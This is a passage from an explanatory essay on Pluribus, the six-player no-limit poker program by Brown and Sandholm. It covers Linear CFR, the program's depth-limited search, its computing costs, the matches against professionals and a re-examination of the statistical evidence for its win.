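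Part of the reason may lie in poker itself. When one of three players folds early, the rest of the hand is much like heads-up poker, because what one remaining player wins, the other loses. Abou Risk and Szafron used this by giving their three-player program separate two-player strategies that took over once somebody had folded. Poker players also have little chance to coordinate. Facebook AI (2019), which employed Brown by the time of Pluribus, gave this as a reason why self-play might work in poker but fail in other games with several players.

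Gibson (2013) proved in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that, under certain conditions, CFR stops making strictly dominated choices, however many players there are. A choice is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. In Kuhn's game, for example, folding a king to a bet is strictly dominated because the king always wins the showdown. Once everyone has stopped making such choices, others may become dominated, and so on, and the proof covers all of these. This is a much weaker guarantee than reaching an equilibrium, but it may cover much of what separates strong players from weak ones. In a small poker game, avoiding dominated choices was enough to win a mock tournament.

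Gibson also built a three-player program that won its events at the 2012 competition and beat the previous champions. All these victories were over other programs at three-player limit hold'em. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who did not work on Pluribus, told Scientific American that earlier results had shown the techniques working "pretty well" with three players. He said it was not clear that they would be enough against the best professionals.

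The most informative sign came in 2018, when Brown and colleagues built the heads-up program Modicum. It looked only part of the way through a hand, then let the imagined opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest. They computed its blueprint in 700 core hours, against about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8 and 250,000 for Slumbot, both of which it beat. They also tested how much the search contributed (win rates in mbb/game, with 95% margins of error):

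| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search, with one fixed way of playing the rest | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search, with several ways of playing the rest | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Search turned a mediocre blueprint that took little computation into a program slightly better than one that had taken nearly 3,000 times as much. Brown and colleagues wrote that many of their ideas extended to games with more than two players. Their paper gave readers good reason to think that the size of the game was no longer the main obstacle in six-player poker. It was still unknown whether a strategy without a theoretical guarantee could beat professionals.

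### How Pluribus worked

Sandholm and Brown aimed for a program that would consistently beat strong humans at six-player poker in practice, rather than trying to find an equilibrium. They kept the two-part design of Libratus, with a blueprint computed in advance and search during play.

Six copies of the program produced the blueprint by playing each other, starting from random play and using no records of human games. Like Libratus, the program used a form of CFR in which one copy at a time tries every action available to it.

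Pluribus used a faster variant called Linear CFR early in training. Brown's talk gives an example with three possible actions, worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000 chips. A program that starts by choosing each action a third of the time averages about −333,333 chips, so its regrets are +333,333, +333,334 and −666,667. It should always choose the action worth 1 chip, but the third action's large loss leaves the other two with almost equal regrets, and each later round widens the gap by only one chip. CFR+, the variant that solved heads-up limit, needs 471,407 rounds before it always makes the right choice.

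Linear CFR multiplies the regrets from round *t* by *t*, so that early mistakes soon count for little. After *T* rounds, the share of the total weight that belongs to the first round is

1 / (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = 2 / (*T*(*T* + 1)).

After 100 rounds, the first round has about 0.02% of the total weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting. In the example, Linear CFR needs only 970 rounds. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Linear CFR made the real computation about three times faster, and that skipping actions with very bad regrets in 95% of rounds made it about twice as fast.

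Pluribus normally followed the blueprint only in the first round of betting. From the second round on, it searched. So did Libratus from the third round, but Libratus always solved the hand to its end, and every extra player multiplies the number of ways a hand can continue. Pluribus looked a few actions ahead and stopped. At each stopping point, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chose one of four ways to play the rest:

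- The blueprint itself.
- The blueprint with a bias toward folding.
- The blueprint with a bias toward calling.
- The blueprint with a bias toward raising.

Modicum had created its biased versions by multiplying one action's probability by ten and rescaling. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased toward folding has weights of 200, 50 and 30, so it folds 71% of the time, calls 18% and raises 11%.

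The players make these choices without seeing each other's. With three players left, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the program estimates what each is worth by simulating the rest of the hand. If Pluribus planned to bluff too much, an imagined opponent could switch to the version that calls more often, and the bluffs would lose money in the calculation. So the solution has to be reasonably balanced, even though it covers only the next few actions. Pluribus also gave itself a choice of versions. In Modicum only the opponent had one, which tended to make the program too defensive.

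Pluribus also needed an assumption about earlier play. In the coin game that Brown and Sandholm used to explain Libratus's search, Ben assumed that Anna had followed the blueprint when she decided whether to sell her coin, so she could exploit him by deviating from it. Pluribus reduced this danger by starting each calculation at the beginning of the current betting round, even if several players had already acted. It kept its own earlier actions fixed but allowed the others to have played differently anywhere in that round. If Anna's decision and Ben's guess fell in the same round, the calculation would include her decision and the trick would fail. Pluribus still assumed that everyone had followed its model in earlier rounds, so the method had no guarantee.

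Finally, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold and only then looked up the action for its actual cards. This kept its bets from giving away its hand. A search took between 1 and 33 seconds. When six copies played each other, a hand lasted about 20 seconds, roughly half the time that professionals take.

### What it cost

Brown and Sandholm computed the blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. They estimated the cost at about $144, based on the reduced rates that cloud companies charge for spare capacity. Kahn gives 128,400 core hours, which must be an error, because 64 cores running for eight days come to about 12,300.

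| Program | Game | Core hours for the blueprint | Processors in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Heads-up no-limit | 3 million | 100 |
| Modicum (2018) | Heads-up no-limit | 700 | 1, with 4 cores |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit | 12,400 | 2, with 28 cores |

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors during play.

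Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) compares Pluribus's 12,400 core hours with 15 million for Libratus, a ratio of about 1,200. But the 15 million included experiments and idle cores. Training alone took 3 million, which gives a ratio of about 240. The cost ratio is nearly 700 ($100,000 for Libratus against $144 for Pluribus), partly because the price per core hour differed. At Pluribus's rate, three million core hours would cost about $35,000. The $144 also covers only one run, leaving out earlier versions of the program, test games and the sixteen years that Sandholm's laboratory had already spent on the subject.

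Even so, the larger game took far less computing, the opposite of what a forecaster would have predicted from its size. Facebook AI said that the older methods would not have coped with six players even with 10,000 times as much computing.

Brown attributed Pluribus's low computing needs to its search. In answers that the pseudonymous writer gwern collected in *Pluribus*, a 2019 discussion thread, he said the search was "picking up so much of the slack" that the program did not need an excellent blueprint. He thought a strong six-player program would probably have been infeasible without search. He and Sandholm estimated that stopping the search early reduced the computing and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

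Brown and Sandholm did not measure what each part of Pluribus added to its win rate, because games against humans cost too much and luck plays too large a role. The best available measurement comes from Modicum, where search improved the win rate by 63 mbb/game against Baby Tartanian8 and 22 against Slumbot. Those were two-player matches against other programs, but they support Brown's explanation.

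### The matches

Pluribus played professionals in two formats, with either one copy of the program and five humans at the table or five copies and one human. Every player began each hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds, half the depth of the Claudico and Libratus matches.

Thirteen professionals took part in the games between Pluribus and five humans, which covered 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. They included Greg Merson, who won the World Series of Poker main event in 2012, Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best six-player cash game player in the world, and all four professionals who had lost to Libratus. They played online from home under aliases, knew which player was Pluribus, and had no time limit on decisions.

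In the one-human games, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias had won four World Poker Tour titles, and Ferguson had won the World Series of Poker main event in 2000. Loeliger played another 5,000 hands in this format after Brown and Sandholm submitted the final version of their paper.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb/game) | Standard error | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
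| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 |

Loeliger's figures come from Facebook AI, and the rest come from Brown and Sandholm. Loeliger's p value follows from the margin and standard error. In the one-human games, the margin is what the human lost per hand to the five copies of Pluribus together.

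The professionals who spoke publicly were impressed. Jason Les, who had also played Claudico and Libratus, called Pluribus "an absolute monster bluffer". Elias praised its ability to mix its actions randomly, which he said people try to do and mostly can't. In line with players' usual view, Pluribus tried limping during training and gave it up, except from the small blind, where a player has already put in half the bet. But it often made a "donk bet", opening the betting in a round after calling in the previous one, which most players consider a mistake.

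### Checking the statistics

In the five-human games, Pluribus's margin was 47.7 / 25.0 = 1.91 standard errors above zero. An exactly break-even player would win by at least that much 2.8% of the time through luck, which matches the p value Brown and Sandholm report.

Facebook AI gives a p value of 0.021 for the same games. The difference probably comes from 13 hands that the humans played beyond the planned 10,000, which Brown and Sandholm left out. Including them raises the margin to 50.9 mbb/game, or 2.04 standard errors, which matches Facebook AI's p value. Pluribus won about 33 big blinds on those 13 hands. The researchers were right to leave them out, since they had set the length in advance, but the difference shows how much a few hands can change the result.

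The choice of test matters more. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which counts only luck in Pluribus's favour. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large results the other way, doubles the p value to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The humans' lead over Claudico in 2015 was about as large in standard errors and would also have been significant by a one-tailed test, but Carnegie Mellon called that match a statistical tie and the Pluribus match a win.

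A one-tailed test is defensible when the question is whether a program is profitable. But the evidence from the five-human games is only about as strong as the evidence that the 2015 professionals were better than Claudico. Someone with no previous opinion should come away about 97% sure that Pluribus had an edge but very unsure how large it was, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 mbb/game to a win of 97.

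Unlike the humans of 2015, Pluribus has a second result, from the one-human games, in which Elias and Ferguson together lost by 2.2 standard errors. Combined with the five-human games, this gives odds of about one in 500 that luck alone would produce so strong a result. Adding Loeliger's hands lowers the average loss in the one-human games to 23 mbb/game but also lowers the standard error, so the combined odds hardly change.

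The two formats also make up for each other's weaknesses. Five copies of Pluribus could not plot against a human, since they did not adapt to anyone. But five players with the same habits might still hurt a sixth without plotting, as Anna and Ben did to the other player in the coin game. At the table with five humans, any such effect would have worked against Pluribus, and it still came out ahead.

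### Objections

Ten thousand hands is a small sample for no-limit poker. Pluribus was losing before AIVAT corrected the results for luck, so its win depends on that correction. Brown and Sandholm say AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes the 10,000 hands worth about 90,000, fewer than in the Libratus match but more than in the Claudico match. They could not apply the full correction to the individual humans, because it requires knowing a player's whole strategy. The five-human games therefore can't show which of the thirteen players, if any, were better than Pluribus.

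This affects whether Pluribus can be called "superhuman". Loeliger lost 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, so his true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 25 to a gain of 15. Pluribus had an edge over a group of excellent professionals, and probably over most of them individually, but nobody has shown that it was better than the best of them.

The stakes were also modest. The professionals in the five-human games shared $50,000, earning an average of $1 per hand and between $0.40 and $1.60. Each mbb/game a player won added half a cent per hand. Winning 50 mbb/game therefore added $0.25 a hand, while the same edge in a real game with a $100 big blind is worth $5. The total was fixed, so as a group the humans earned the same whether or not they beat Pluribus. If this made some of them careless, it helped the program. But at about 180 hands an hour, they typically earned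 $180 an hour, and they had their reputations to consider among themselves, if not in public.

Another objection is that Pluribus played a fixed strategy, without Libratus's overnight repairs, so an opponent who found a flaw could have exploited it repeatedly. Brown and Sandholm point out that humans learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience. Facebook AI says the professionals had ample time to look for weaknesses, and the program's results did not decline over the 12 days. But thirteen people shared five seats over 10,000 hands, so they averaged fewer than 4,000 hands each, and Pluribus was barely involved in many of those. The players who faced Libratus played 30,000 hands each.

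According to a press report that gwern quotes, Elias was unimpressed by a version of Pluribus he played in the spring of 2019. "You could find holes in the way it played," he said, and it bluffed too often. The researchers took suggestions from him and other players, then changed the program and retrained it. Elias later said he could no longer find any holes. In the same thread, another commenter reported that one of the professionals had told an audience in Vancouver that Pluribus was not that strong and definitely had holes. This account is second-hand and the player is unnamed. Gwern replied that nobody had exploited those holes.

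Outsiders could not settle the question by playing Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm published a detailed description but kept the code private because they feared people would use it to cheat in online games. Two companies in which both men had a stake also held exclusive rights to most of the code. By contrast, anyone could play Cepheus on its website.

### Has the verdict held?

No later work seems to have overturned the result, but nobody seems to have staged another match to test it either. Card Player's 2026 retrospective says that Pluribus "dominated" and that the contest between humans and machines at the poker table is over. "Dominated" is too strong for a margin of 1.9 standard errors, which is significant at the 95% level only on a one-tailed test. The theoretical difficulties remain. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information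 Games* (2025) still tests its new exact method mainly on three-player Kuhn poker, which has only four cards and takes the method under 2.5 seconds to solve. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) reports that an older self-play method gets closer to equilibrium than CFR in a range of multiplayer games, so CFR's success at the six-player table did not depend on being the best way to reach equilibrium. The weakness that Anna and Ben exploited in the coin game is also now a practical problem. Card Player describes a video that resurfaced in January 2026 of more than twenty computers in one house, apparently running poker accounts that shared their private cards.
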